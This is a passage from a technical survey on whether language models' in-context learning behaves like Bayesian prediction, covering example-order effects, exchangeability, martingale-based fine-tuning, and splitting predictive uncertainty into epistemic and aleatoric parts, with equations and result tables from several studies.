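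Unusual orders can still greatly reduce accuracy. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen recent models 2,000 short texts, 1,100 of one kind and 900 of another, and asked which kind was more common. The texts had no labels, so this isn't quite in-context learning, but the order shouldn't affect the answer here either. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order patterns, with a gap of 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90 for Llama 4 Maverick.

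Most models did best when the majority came first, the opposite of the bias in GPT-3. This may be partly because they didn't work through the whole list. The researchers read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, and 72% of the traces dealt mainly with consecutive texts from the beginning of the list, usually stopping within the first 200.

### Putting a price on order

Order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but Chlon and colleagues propose measuring how much they increase log loss. A model that changes its forecast from 0.600 to 0.601 when the examples are shuffled fails an exact test, but the change is too small for anyone using the forecast to notice.

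Let $b_t$ be the Bayesian reference's forecast for observation $t$ and $q_t$ the model's. On one particular sequence, the model's extra log loss is the sum of $\log_2\big(b_t(y_t)/q_t(y_t)\big)$. Individual terms can be negative, because a worse forecaster sometimes gets lucky. If the data come from the reference, however, each term's expected value is a KL divergence, which gives the sum mentioned earlier:

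$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(q)-L_n(b)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t\,\|\,q_t)\big],$$

where $L_n$ is the total log loss over $n$ observations. If the data instead follow some other process $p$, each term becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|q_t)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|b_t)$, and the total can be negative. For example, the transformer that Feder and Urbanke trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 would beat a Bayesian with a uniform prior on such coins.

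To isolate the effect of order, take a fixed set of examples and draw an ordering σ at random. Let $q^\sigma$ be the model's forecast after that ordering, and let $\bar q$ be the mean of these forecasts over all the orderings. This mean is the order-averaged predictor. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q^\sigma)\big]}_{\text{one ordering, on average}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{order-averaged predictor}}+\underbrace{\sum_y b(y)\Big(\log_2 \bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[\log_2 q^\sigma(y)\big]\Big)}_{\text{gain from averaging}}$$

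The gain can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It is zero if every ordering produces the same forecast.

Suppose two orderings are equally likely, and the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 after one and 0.7 after the other. Their average is 0.6. The table gives the excess loss in bits for three possible Bayesian answers.

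| Bayesian answer | One ordering, on average | Order-averaged predictor | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0.7 | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.023 |

If the correct probability is 0.6, the two orderings lose 0.029 and 0.033 bits, and averaging their predictions removes the whole error. If it is 0.9, averaging barely helps, because nearly all the loss comes from a bias that both orderings share.

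If the right answer is 0.7, the one ordering that gives 0.7 would do better than the average, but finding it requires more labelled data. Li and colleagues reached over 98% of the best available accuracy on classification tasks by trying 16 to 32 orderings, but they needed about 250 extra labelled examples for reliable results. Orderings chosen for one set of mathematics problems did no better than random ones on another. Averaging needs no extra labels, but each additional ordering requires another run of the model.

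For a forecast with two outcomes, the gain is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\sigma(q^\sigma)}{2\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}$$

in nats, the unit of log loss for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). In the example, the variance is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.030 bits, close to the exact 0.031. Averaging $k$ randomly chosen orderings divides the remaining variance by $k$, so it should achieve a fraction $1-1/k$ of the full gain.

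### Measurements on Qwen2.5

Chlon and colleagues made most of their measurements on Qwen2.5 models, which are now several generations old. For coin flips, they compare the models with a Bayesian who has a Beta(½,½) prior and, after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, gives heads a probability of $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. With 256 flips in a single order, the excess over this reference was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model.

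The models also seem to use the number of heads internally. When the researchers copied part of the 7B model's internal state from one prompt into another with a different count, the forecast moved about 85% to 88% of the way towards the first prompt's forecast. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

Coins are an easy case. In a regression task where the models predicted a digit from one input, the excess after 100 examples was 0.13 bits for the smaller model and 0.16 bits for the larger. With two inputs, it was about 0.32 bits for both. These figures include all departures from the reference, not only order effects.

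The next table shows how much averaging over orderings helps on more practical tasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems, here in multiple-choice form. The evidence questions come with passages that have no set order, though the model has to read them in some order.

| Task and model | Orderings averaged | Reduction in log loss (nats) |
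|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 0.0023 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 0.048 |
| Evidence questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 0.104 per token |
| Evidence questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 0.0098 per token |

On MMLU, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could be chance. The averaged predictor got 359 of 1,200 questions wrong. The model got 319 of these wrong in every order tried, so averaging over orders couldn't correct them.

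The GSM8K figures agree well with the $1-1/k$ rule. Averaging two, four and eight orderings reduced the loss by 0.026, 0.041 and 0.048 nats. Dividing these by 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 gives a full gain of 0.053 to 0.054 nats. Four orderings therefore provide most of the benefit, and going from eight to a hundred would add little.

The same 7B model gained about 45 times as much on the evidence questions as on MMLU, although one figure is per token and the other per question. The order of examples can thus matter much more on one task than on another.

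In another experiment, the researchers changed the position numbers that Qwen2.5 7B received, without changing its weights or the text. Normally, the numbers run from the start of the prompt to the end. When they restart at every example, they still show the word order within each example but no longer show where the example falls in the list. On a prediction task with 16 examples, this cut the variance of the forecast across orderings about 21-fold, from 0.0051 to 0.00024. The typical change in probability fell from 0.07 to 0.016.

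But the average log loss rose by 0.020, from 0.616 to 0.636. The original order variance should have added only about 0.01 nats to the loss, so the order-averaged forecast must have become worse by about 0.03 nats, possibly because the model had never seen restarted numbers in training. Making a model less sensitive to order doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

### What a low price leaves open

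Before computing the coin figures, the researchers mixed each of the model's raw forecasts with 1% of a uniform forecast, so a probability $q$ became $0.99q+0.005$. This mixing keeps the log loss finite if the model gives zero probability to something that happens. By their general bound, it adds at most 0.0145 bits to the loss. With only two outcomes, the maximum is 0.0072 bits, so the mixing can't account for all of the excess.

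The floor can also hide errors. If the Bayesian probability of tails is 0.05 and the model gives it 0.0001, the excess is 0.38 bits without the floor and 0.10 bits with it. Chlon and colleagues distinguish the floored predictor from the model's native behaviour.

They also rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to sum to 1. With only four flips in the prompt, the smaller model gave about 9% of its probability to other continuations, a loss of about 0.14 bits. That is more than ten times the order-averaged predictor's reported distance from the Bayesian forecast, 0.011 bits. By 256 flips, nearly all of the probability was on heads and tails, so rescaling made little difference.

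Another problem is that almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer after 256 flips. If 179 of them are heads, the observed frequency is 0.6992 and the Bayesian forecast is 0.6984. Using one in place of the other adds about two millionths of a bit to the loss, thousands of times less than the excess for either Qwen model. We therefore can't tell from the results at 256 flips whether the models are Bayesian or simply track frequencies.

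The comparison with a maximum-likelihood predictor, which forecasts the observed frequency, addresses this by including shorter prompts. It uses the order-averaged predictor and measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the model's forecast to each alternative. With four flips, the models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the maximum-likelihood forecast by 0.134 and 0.147 bits. The difference fell to 0.007 bits at 16 flips and was gone by 256.

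This test is easy to pass because the Bayesian forecast always lies between the observed frequency and 1/2. Even a forecaster that ignored the flips and always answered 1/2 would be closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the frequency. The test is especially easy after four heads, when the observed frequency gives tails no chance at all. The distances are better evidence. After four flips, the order-averaged forecasts were 0.011 and 0.019 bits from the Bayesian ones, while a forecaster that always answered 1/2 would be about 0.7 bits away after four heads, so Qwen2.5 clearly learns from short sequences of flips in roughly the right way.

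The researchers also trained small transformers on coin flips with five positional encoding setups, including one with no encoding. Without encodings, the variance across orderings was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error. With encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that the encoding breaks exchangeability, not the architecture.

That doesn't follow for language models. These small networks forecast from a pooled summary of the prompt. Without positional encodings, that summary is by design the same whatever the order of the examples, so the near-zero variance was guaranteed. Language models have a causal mask, and Haviv and colleagues showed that models with such a mask can learn positions without encodings. Similarly, in *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models*, Hassan, Loka and colleagues (2025) found that removing the encodings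 from the causal part of their network made no significant difference to its predictions.

Even with encodings, the small networks' forecasts typically moved by only 0.001 (a variance of 10⁻⁶), compared with 0.07 for Qwen2.5. The encodings make order effects possible, but training seems to determine their size. The small networks were trained only on exchangeable flips, whereas a language model learns from text, where order usually matters.

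An average over random orderings is also a poor guide to systematic ones. The labels of 2,000 texts, 1,100 of one kind and 900 of the other, can be arranged in about 10⁵⁹⁶ ways, and only one puts the whole majority first. A uniform average gives that arrangement almost no weight, but sorting a spreadsheet by label before pasting it into a prompt can produce it. Shorter prompts can also end up sorted by chance. With two examples of each label, this happens in a third of random orderings.

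Whether excess losses of 0.020 and 0.011 bits are small also depends on the purpose. They matter for estimating epistemic uncertainty, though not for forecasting the next flip. After 256 flips of a coin with a uniform prior, the mutual information between the next flip and the coin's bias is about 0.003 bits, so the losses are roughly seven and four times as large. Order effects alone produce a variance of 0.0051 in the 16-example task, which is nearly 40% of the epistemic variance of 0.0132 for a coin after 16 evenly split flips.

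### When order carries meaning

Averaging over orderings makes sense only if the order is arbitrary. Chlon and colleagues included a control task in which the first example determined how to read the others. Restarting the position numbers in that task raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because it removed information that the model needed. Wakayama and Suzuki point out that the Bayesian forecast can depend on the order of the examples if the examples depend on one another.

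Order matters for the coin that Gupta and colleagues switched halfway from a 0.75 to a 0.25 chance of heads. After the switch, someone who recognizes it gives heads a probability of about 0.25, while someone who sees the flips shuffled would say 0.5. The shuffled forecast's expected log loss is 0.19 bits per flip higher, a difference far larger than the order effects that Chlon and colleagues measured on coins.

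Data with a natural order don't always need to be presented in that order. Hassan and colleagues predicted electrical recordings of brain activity and included the time of each measurement in the input, so shuffling the points lost no information about time. With 16 points to predict, averaging over 128 random prediction orders gave a log likelihood of 1.07 per point, compared with 0.85 for chronological order. Some of this improvement comes from the averaging itself.

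A restaurant-review prompt usually doesn't specify whether the order of its examples matters, so a Bayesian may have to infer that too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a coin was swapped for another after the fifth of ten flips, and considers every bias equally likely for each coin. Five heads followed by five tails are 77 times more likely if there was a swap than if there wasn't, so the probability of a swap rises to 80% and the forecast probability of heads on the next flip falls to 0.21. If the same ten flips alternate between heads and tails, the forecast stays at about 0.50.

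This forecaster follows Bayes' rule but isn't exchangeable, so some order sensitivity in an ordinary prompt might reflect reasonable doubt about how the examples arose. That explanation doesn't apply to the tests by Falck and colleagues, who stated in their prompts that the observations were independent. Nor does it justify an uncertainty estimate that assumes exchangeability, because the assumption is false whether the sensitivity comes from a reasonable prior or from a quirk of the network.

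## Can a model be made more consistent with Bayesian prediction?

Averaging forecasts over several orderings reduces order sensitivity without changing the model. Some researchers have tried designing or training small networks so that the order of the examples matters less. Others have tried using prompts or further training to stop an existing language model's forecasts from drifting.

### Shuffling, a penalty and a mask

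Ye and Namkoong tried three methods on transformers trained on simulated linear regressions, for which they could compute the exact Bayesian forecast.

The simplest approach was to shuffle the examples in each training sequence, so that the network had no consistent order to learn. But these sequences were already exchangeable, so a shuffled copy is as probable as the original. Shuffling therefore doesn't change which forecaster has the lowest expected log loss. Its only possible benefit is to help the network find that forecaster from a limited sample.

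The second method targets the martingale property directly. It adds a penalty to the log loss if the forecast for the next observation differs from the forecast for the one after it. Leaving out the inputs, the loss for one sequence is

$$-\sum_t \log \hat p(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t})+\lambda\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(Y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t})\,\|\,\hat p(Y_{t+2}\mid y_{1:t})\big),$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Looking two steps ahead is enough, because if the two forecasts agree after every possible history, the forecasts for all later observations agree too. The network doesn't output a two-step forecast, so the researchers estimated it by simulating the next observation 50 times and combining the forecasts that followed. This makes training considerably more expensive.

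The third method redesigns the network to merge each input with its label into a single token. The network then no longer needs positions to match labels to inputs, so the method drops the positional encodings. The case to be predicted has a zero in place of its label, and a modified mask lets it attend to itself and to the completed pairs before it.

The redesigned network did best. Its predictive resampling came orders of magnitude closer to the exact posterior than that of the GPT-2 networks that used the other methods, even though it had 0.2 million parameters and they had 9 million. After training on sequences of only eight examples, it also forecast well on longer ones, where an unmodified GPT-2 did badly. Removing the positional encodings from GPT-2 also gave a strong baseline.

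The merged tokens and the missing positional encodings may explain more of the improvement than the mask does. As Ye and Namkoong describe the mask, each completed pair still attends only to itself and earlier pairs. The mask is therefore causal, and in a network with twelve layers it still lets order affect the forecast.

### Ignoring order is not enough

Other masks let all the observed examples attend to one another, which makes the next forecast independent of their order. Mittal and colleagues point out that earlier researchers mistook this for exchangeability. In their three-observation model, the probability of a 0 on the third observation is the average of the first two values. The model's forecasts don't depend on order, but they lack the martingale property. If the first observation is 1, the chance of a 0 is 1/3 on the next observation and 5/6 on the one after. Ye and Namkoong's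 penalty would be 0.89 bits at that point, so it would detect the violation.

Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes*, use a measure that detects it too. Neural processes are close relatives of prior-data fitted networks: they take a set of observed points and forecast the values at new inputs. The measure starts with the probability $q$ that a model gives to a whole sequence and averages it over all $n!$ orderings:

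$$\hat q(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} q(y_{\sigma(1)},\dots,y_{\sigma(n)}).$$

The result is exchangeable by construction. If the true distribution $p$ is exchangeable as well, the model's distance from it splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat q\,\|\,p)+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\hat q)}_{\text{KL gap}}.$$

The order-averaged predictor averages forecasts for the next observation, whereas $\hat q$ averages the probabilities of entire sequences. The three-observation model's forecasts don't depend on order, so averaging them changes nothing. But the model gives 1, 1, 0 a probability of 4/9 and its two reorderings 1/9 each, while $\hat q$ gives each of the three 2/9. The KL gap is 0.22 bits.

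A forecaster that ignores the data can have a KL gap of zero without being useful, so Mortimer and colleagues report accuracy as well. A zero gap over a short sequence also doesn't guarantee that a prior exists. In this example, $\hat q$ is exchangeable but assigns zero probability to both 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, which no mixture of coins can do.

Mortimer and colleagues compared two neural processes on smooth random curves. One let all the observed points attend to one another, and the other used a causal mask. Each network started with 20 points and then forecast 40 more, receiving the true value after each forecast. The two had similar KL gaps, even though only the first ignored the order of its context. They conclude that most of the inconsistency comes from how forecasts fit together as the context grows. Because the networks always received true values, the experiment doesn't show what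 happens when a network's own errors feed back into its context, as they do in predictive resampling.

A network can also come close to Bayesian forecasts without built-in invariance to order. The transformer in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* closely matched a hierarchical Bayesian model in linear regression, even though its causal mask and rotary positional encodings allow order effects.

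### What invariance costs

Generating long sequences takes much more computation when a network is order-invariant. With a causal mask, later examples don't affect the vectors computed for earlier ones, so the network can store and reuse those vectors. With full attention, every new example changes all of them, so the network has to recompute them. Mittal and colleagues calculate that the total computation then grows with the cube of the sequence length, compared with the square for a causal network. For 200 examples, that is about 2.7 million pairwise comparisons per attention layer instead of about 20,000.

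Measured slowdowns are smaller because attention is only part of the computation and hardware does much of the work in parallel. In the tests by Mortimer and colleagues, the order-invariant network took 1.2 times as long as the causal one to generate predictions one by one for the random curves, and 3.6 times as long for temperature records.

Invariance didn't improve accuracy in either study. Mittal and colleagues found that the two designs did about equally well on sequences no longer than those used in training. On longer sequences the causal network was about 10% better, and it used training data up to 20% more efficiently. Ye and Namkoong's results may favour the same kind of network. Their transformer did best on long sequences, and although they call it "exchangeable", its mask, as described, resembles the causal one in Mittal and colleagues' later study.

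A causal mask also makes training more efficient, because the network can learn in one pass from its forecasts after one example, after two, and so on. A network with full attention can't do this, because it would have access to the answers. The table shows the change in average log likelihood, in nats per prediction, when Mortimer and colleagues replaced the order-invariant network with a causal one. Positive numbers are improvements.

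| Task | Causal, ordinary training | Causal, trained at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Random curves | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| Synthetic data tables | −0.020 | +0.007 |
| Temperature, filling gaps | −0.011 | +0.018 |
| Temperature, forecasting | +0.030 | +0.690 |

The mask by itself slightly reduced accuracy on most tasks, but the richer training usually more than offset this loss. The largest improvement, 0.690, fell to 0.061 when the networks predicted the temperatures one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier predictions.

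As a compromise, Hassan and colleagues use a network that encodes the observed examples once, with full attention, and then adds generated examples under a causal mask. Sampling was up to 20 times faster and used up to 7 times less memory, with nearly the same accuracy. The design suits predictive resampling because every run starts from the same observed examples and can share their encoding. However, the generated examples carry positional information, so their order can still affect later forecasts, which are the ones that need to be consistent.

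All these networks were small compared with a language model, and their examples had a fixed format. Ye and Namkoong identify the varying length of examples in a prompt as an obstacle for such designs. Working with an existing language model may be more practical.

### Letting a language model settle

Kim and colleagues measured the drift in a language model's repeated answers with a procedure they call prompted predictive resampling:

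1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and ask it for a list of answers, one letter per line, drawn at random according to how likely it considers each option.
2. Before each answer, read the probabilities of the options directly from the model's output.
3. Generate many such lists and average the probabilities at each position.

The martingale property requires these averages to stay constant, but for a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's averages levelled off only after about five answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a few earlier answers provide information about the model's uncertainty, which makes its later forecasts steadier. They also note that constant averages don't prove that the property holds.

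Seed answers placed at the start of the list can shorten the drift. These answers come from asking the model the question several times independently, in the ordinary way. With five seeds, most of the early drift disappeared. Seeding also helped a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B, and preliminary tests on written solutions to math and science problems showed a similar pattern.

Kim and colleagues argue that seeding changes only how quickly the model settles on an average belief, not the belief itself. That would follow if the seeds came from the same prompt as the rest of the list, but they come from an ordinary question without the instruction to produce a list, and this makes a large difference. On CommonsenseQA, the option that Llama favoured over the whole list was correct 50% of the time without seeds and 78% of the time with five. Llama was asked for 100 answers, so a drift over the first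 five can't explain the gap. The seeds must have changed where the lists settled, which makes it hard to regard either result as the model's true belief.

### Training the drift away

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to avoid the drift. Let $\hat p^{(k)}$ be the forecast for the $k$-th answer from now, averaged over several simulated continuations of the same list. The self-consistency loss is

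$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SC}}=\mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\Big[H\big(\mathrm{stopgrad}(\hat p^{(k_2)}),\,\hat p^{(k_1)}\big)\Big],$$

where $H(p,q)=-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$ is the expected log loss from forecasting $q$ when answers follow $p$. The "stopgrad" means that training treats the later forecast as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. In practice, $k_1$ ranges from 1 to 5 and $k_2$ goes up to 6.

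Suppose the average probability of option A is 0.9 for the next answer and 0.6 for the sixth. Training then lowers the 0.9 towards 0.6, whether or not A is correct, because the loss doesn't use the correct answer.

In both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuning did more than seeding to reduce the average difference between forecasts for the next answer and forecasts for later ones. Combining the two methods reduced it most.

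A theorem connects the loss to the martingale property under three assumptions:

- The simulated averages converge to the model's true forecasts as the number of continuations grows.
- After training, the KL divergence between the forecasts at any two distances is at most ε, whatever the earlier answers were.
- Every pair of distances has some chance of appearing in the loss.

Then, for any function $f$ of an answer with values between −1 and 1, and for all $n$ and $k$,

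$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[f(A_{n+k})-f(A_{n+1})\mid A_{1:n}\big]\Big|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

Each option's probability can therefore change by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ on average between the next answer and a later one. If ε is 0.01 nats, the limit is about 0.07.

The theorem depends mainly on its second assumption, that the forecasts at all distances nearly agree. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to turn this into a bound on expected values. Training does not guarantee such agreement, because it only lowers an average loss and covers forecasts no more than six answers ahead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe the theorem as a conditional guarantee.

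The bound proved for new questions is weaker because it uses the average loss instead of a limit that always holds. The comparison between the next answer and any particular later one makes up only 1/25 of the training pairs, so an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats across all pairs would still allow an option's probability to shift by up to 0.35 on average.

### More consistent, sometimes less calibrated

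The next table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, followed by its expected calibration error. To compute this error, the researchers grouped the questions by the model's confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. AI2-ARC contains science questions, and TinyMMLU is a 100-question version of MMLU.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
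| Asking directly | 78.0%, 0.107 | 80.5%, 0.125 | 61.2%, 0.246 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0%, 0.127 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 46.0%, 0.176 |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 74.0%, 0.152 | 77.8%, 0.170 | 59.2%, 0.154 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0%, 0.197 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 61.2%, 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0%, 0.114 | 81.5%, 0.194 | 62.3%, 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0%, 0.067 | 80.5%, 0.085 | 62.2%, 0.157 |

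With five seeds or fine-tuning, accuracy was about the same as when asking directly. The calibration results are mixed. On CommonsenseQA, seeding made the forecasts more consistent, but the calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.152 to 0.197 with more seeds, compared with 0.107 when asking directly. On TinyMMLU, the error fell with more seeds. Fine-tuning with five seeds gave the lowest error on CommonsenseQA and AI2-ARC, but fine-tuning with one seed gave the highest on AI2-ARC.

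Small differences in this table mean little, because the first two tests used only 200 questions each and the third only 100. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.08 with 200 questions and 0.11 with 100, if its confidences were spread evenly over the groups. The 0.067 on CommonsenseQA is about as low as one could expect, while 0.197 is clearly poor.

The results are more favourable on log loss. Five seeds reduced Llama's log loss on CommonsenseQA to 0.88 nats, from 3.04 when the model was asked directly. Assigning equal probability to each of the five options would give 1.61. With 78% accuracy, a loss as high as 3.04 means the model gave almost no probability to the correct answer on many of the questions it got wrong. But the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the probabilities and penalises extreme mistakes less severely, worsened from 0.345 to 0.432.

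Much of the improvement in log loss may therefore come from avoiding extreme probabilities. Simply softening the direct answers might improve it as much, but Kim and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

Results for the other models are mixed. For OLMo 3.1 32B on CommonsenseQA, five seeds raised accuracy from 56% to 75% and cut the calibration error from 0.281 to 0.113. For OLMo 3 7B on TinyMMLU, repeated answers without seeds had the lowest calibration error, 0.094, but they were the least consistent and only 44% accurate. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration.

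### Repeated answers are not new data

Even if the forecasts were perfectly consistent, it would be unclear what their spread measures. In the drug trial, an imagined patient stands for a real person whose outcome would be evidence about the drug, but a model's tenth answer to the same question doesn't stand for any observation that someone could make. The prompt for Llama even instructs it to draw each answer independently of the earlier ones.

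Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B a probability of 0.3. It could produce its list of answers in at least three ways:

| How the model continues the list | Long-run share of A | Variance across lists |
|---|---|---|
| Draws every answer independently | 0.7 in every list | 0 |
| Matches the shares so far, starting from seven As and three Bs | Varies, as Beta(7,3) | 0.019 |
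| Repeats its first answer forever | 1 in 70% of lists, 0 in the rest | 0.21 |

All three have the martingale property and the same average forecast, and the self-consistency loss would not correct any of them. But predictive resampling would classify the uncertainty as entirely aleatoric in the first case, mostly aleatoric in the second and entirely epistemic in the third. If the question has one correct answer, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because looking up the answer would remove it. Yet a model that followed the prompt exactly would produce the first kind of list, so it would appear to have no epistemic uncertainty.

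One could also apply the self-consistency loss to imagined examples of a task, such as new restaurant reviews with their labels. It would then closely resemble Ye and Namkoong's penalty, which pulls together forecasts at different distances. Ye and Namkoong combined their penalty with the log loss on simulated data, which kept the forecasts accurate as well as consistent. Kim and colleagues trained only on repeated answers, so we don't yet know whether their method would improve a language model's uncertainty about a task it learns from examples.

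## How is a model's uncertainty split into what more examples would remove and what they would not?

We can't tell from the spread of a model's repeated answers alone how much of its uncertainty more examples would remove. We also need the average entropy that would be left if θ were known. We can't give a language model the value of θ, so researchers substitute a different set of examples, an imagined answer, or a vector taken from inside the network.

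### Changing the examples

Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, give a model the same question with $L$ different sets of examples. For each set, the model generates ten answers by beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each step. The researchers combine the probabilities of these answers into a forecast $p_l(y)$. If $\bar p$ is the pooled forecast, its entropy divides into

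$$H[\bar p]=\underbrace{\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}H[p_l]}_{\text{average entropy}}+\underbrace{H[\bar p]-\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}H[p_l]}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The disagreement is zero if every set of examples leads to the same forecast.

The method assumes that each set of examples points the model to a latent concept, so changing the examples amounts to sampling concepts. It also treats the ten answers as if they came from models with different weights, although the weights never change. If the answer is a single token, beam search just returns the ten most probable tokens.

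Ling and colleagues tested how well each part identifies wrong answers. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B when every set included at least one example of each label. Semantic entropy is a competing method that first groups answers with the same meaning.

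| Task | Accuracy | Average entropy | Disagreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 59.2% | 0.721 | 0.693 | 0.689 |
| Financial news | 53.7% | 0.804 | 0.659 | 0.649 |
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 0.851 | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 85.2% | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.613 |
| News topics | 83.8% | 0.662 | 0.571 | 0.532 |

The average entropy had the higher AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons across all tasks, model sizes and ways of choosing examples. But Ling and colleagues don't report the AUROC of the pooled entropy $H[\bar p]$, so it is unclear whether splitting that entropy helped.

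To see what the two parts measure, suppose we give an exact Bayesian forecaster with a uniform prior many separate prompts, each with new flips of a coin whose bias is 2/3.

| Flips per prompt | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.894 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.007 |
| No limit | 0.918 | 0 |

More flips remove the disagreement but not the average entropy, which approaches the entropy of a single flip of the coin. So the disagreement behaves like epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy like aleatoric uncertainty.

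But the match is imperfect, because averaging the entropies of forecasts over prompts doesn't remove their epistemic part. For the prompt with seven heads in ten flips, for example, 0.057 of the forecast's 0.918 bits of entropy are epistemic.

Disagreement can also understate uncertainty about θ. Suppose the forecaster's prior is equivalent to having seen 100 heads and 100 tails, and ten flips of a fair coin give five heads. The posterior variance is 0.0012, but the variance of the forecasts across different prompts of ten flips is only 0.00006, about 21 times smaller. The forecasts barely change with the flips, even though the coin's bias is still uncertain. In a language model, the order of the examples also adds disagreement that is unrelated to θ.

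### Opposite names for the same quantity

Ling and colleagues call the disagreement "aleatoric" because it comes from the data in the prompt. They call the average entropy "epistemic" because they attribute it to the model and its decoding. Jayasekera and colleagues use the names the other way round, as is usual in Bayesian machine learning, and they point out the reversal.

| Quantity | Ling and colleagues | Jayasekera and colleagues |
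|---|---|---|
| Information that the answer carries about the latent concept | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Average entropy if the latent concept were known | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

One convention sorts uncertainty by where it comes from, and the other by whether more examples would remove it. For example, a restaurant review might be so ambiguous that half of all readers would call it positive. A forecast of 1/2 is then correct however many examples the prompt contains, so Jayasekera and colleagues, who use the second convention, would call this uncertainty aleatoric. Under the first convention, it is epistemic because it appears as entropy within every prompt.

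Now suppose the labels are "A" and "B" and each prompt has only two examples. Different prompts may suggest opposite meanings for the letters, and more examples would show which meaning is correct. This uncertainty is epistemic in the usual sense, but Ling and colleagues would call it aleatoric.

The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are easy to mix up, even within one paper. Ling and colleagues' main results for Llama 2 13B on the emotion task, with randomly chosen examples, give an AUROC of 0.68 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.59 for aleatoric. When they later compare this model with another, they report the same two values the other way round.

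Two papers can therefore use "aleatoric uncertainty" for opposite things. Their numbers wouldn't be comparable even if the labels were swapped, because the methods estimate different quantities. For ten flips of the coin, the average entropy is 0.894 bits, while the Bayesian aleatoric uncertainty after seven heads is 0.861 bits.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

*Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same split to prompts of up to 256 examples, using Ling and colleagues' names for the two parts. It used six sets of examples for each question and again generated ten answers per set. It concluded that total uncertainty falls mainly because the average entropy, which it calls "epistemic" uncertainty, falls.

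Their results for two larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, only partly support this. The logic puzzles ask for the order of five objects.

| Model and task | Examples | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, news topics | 2 → 256 | 0.148 → 0.065 | 0.057 → 0.026 | 0.091 → 0.039 |
| 14B, logic puzzles | 1 → 240 | 0.345 → 0.245 | 0.229 → 0.124 | 0.116 → 0.121 |
| 32B, news topics | 2 → 128 | 0.220 → 0.049 | 0.151 → 0.018 | 0.069 → 0.030 |
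| 32B, logic puzzles | 1 → 120 | 0.353 → 0.202 | 0.121 → 0.082 | 0.232 → 0.120 |

Accuracy rose in all four cases. The average entropy accounts for most of the reduction in the second and third rows, and the disagreement for most of it in the other two.

The 14B model's disagreement on the logic puzzles was about the same with 240 examples as with one, whereas a Bayesian's forecasts from different sets of 240 examples should nearly agree. Wang and colleagues suggest that long prompts add noise of their own.

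Each of these puzzles also has only one right answer, so none of the uncertainty is inherent in the task. A model may identify the task correctly and still be unable to work out the order of the objects. More examples might not fix this, and neither part of the split measures it separately.

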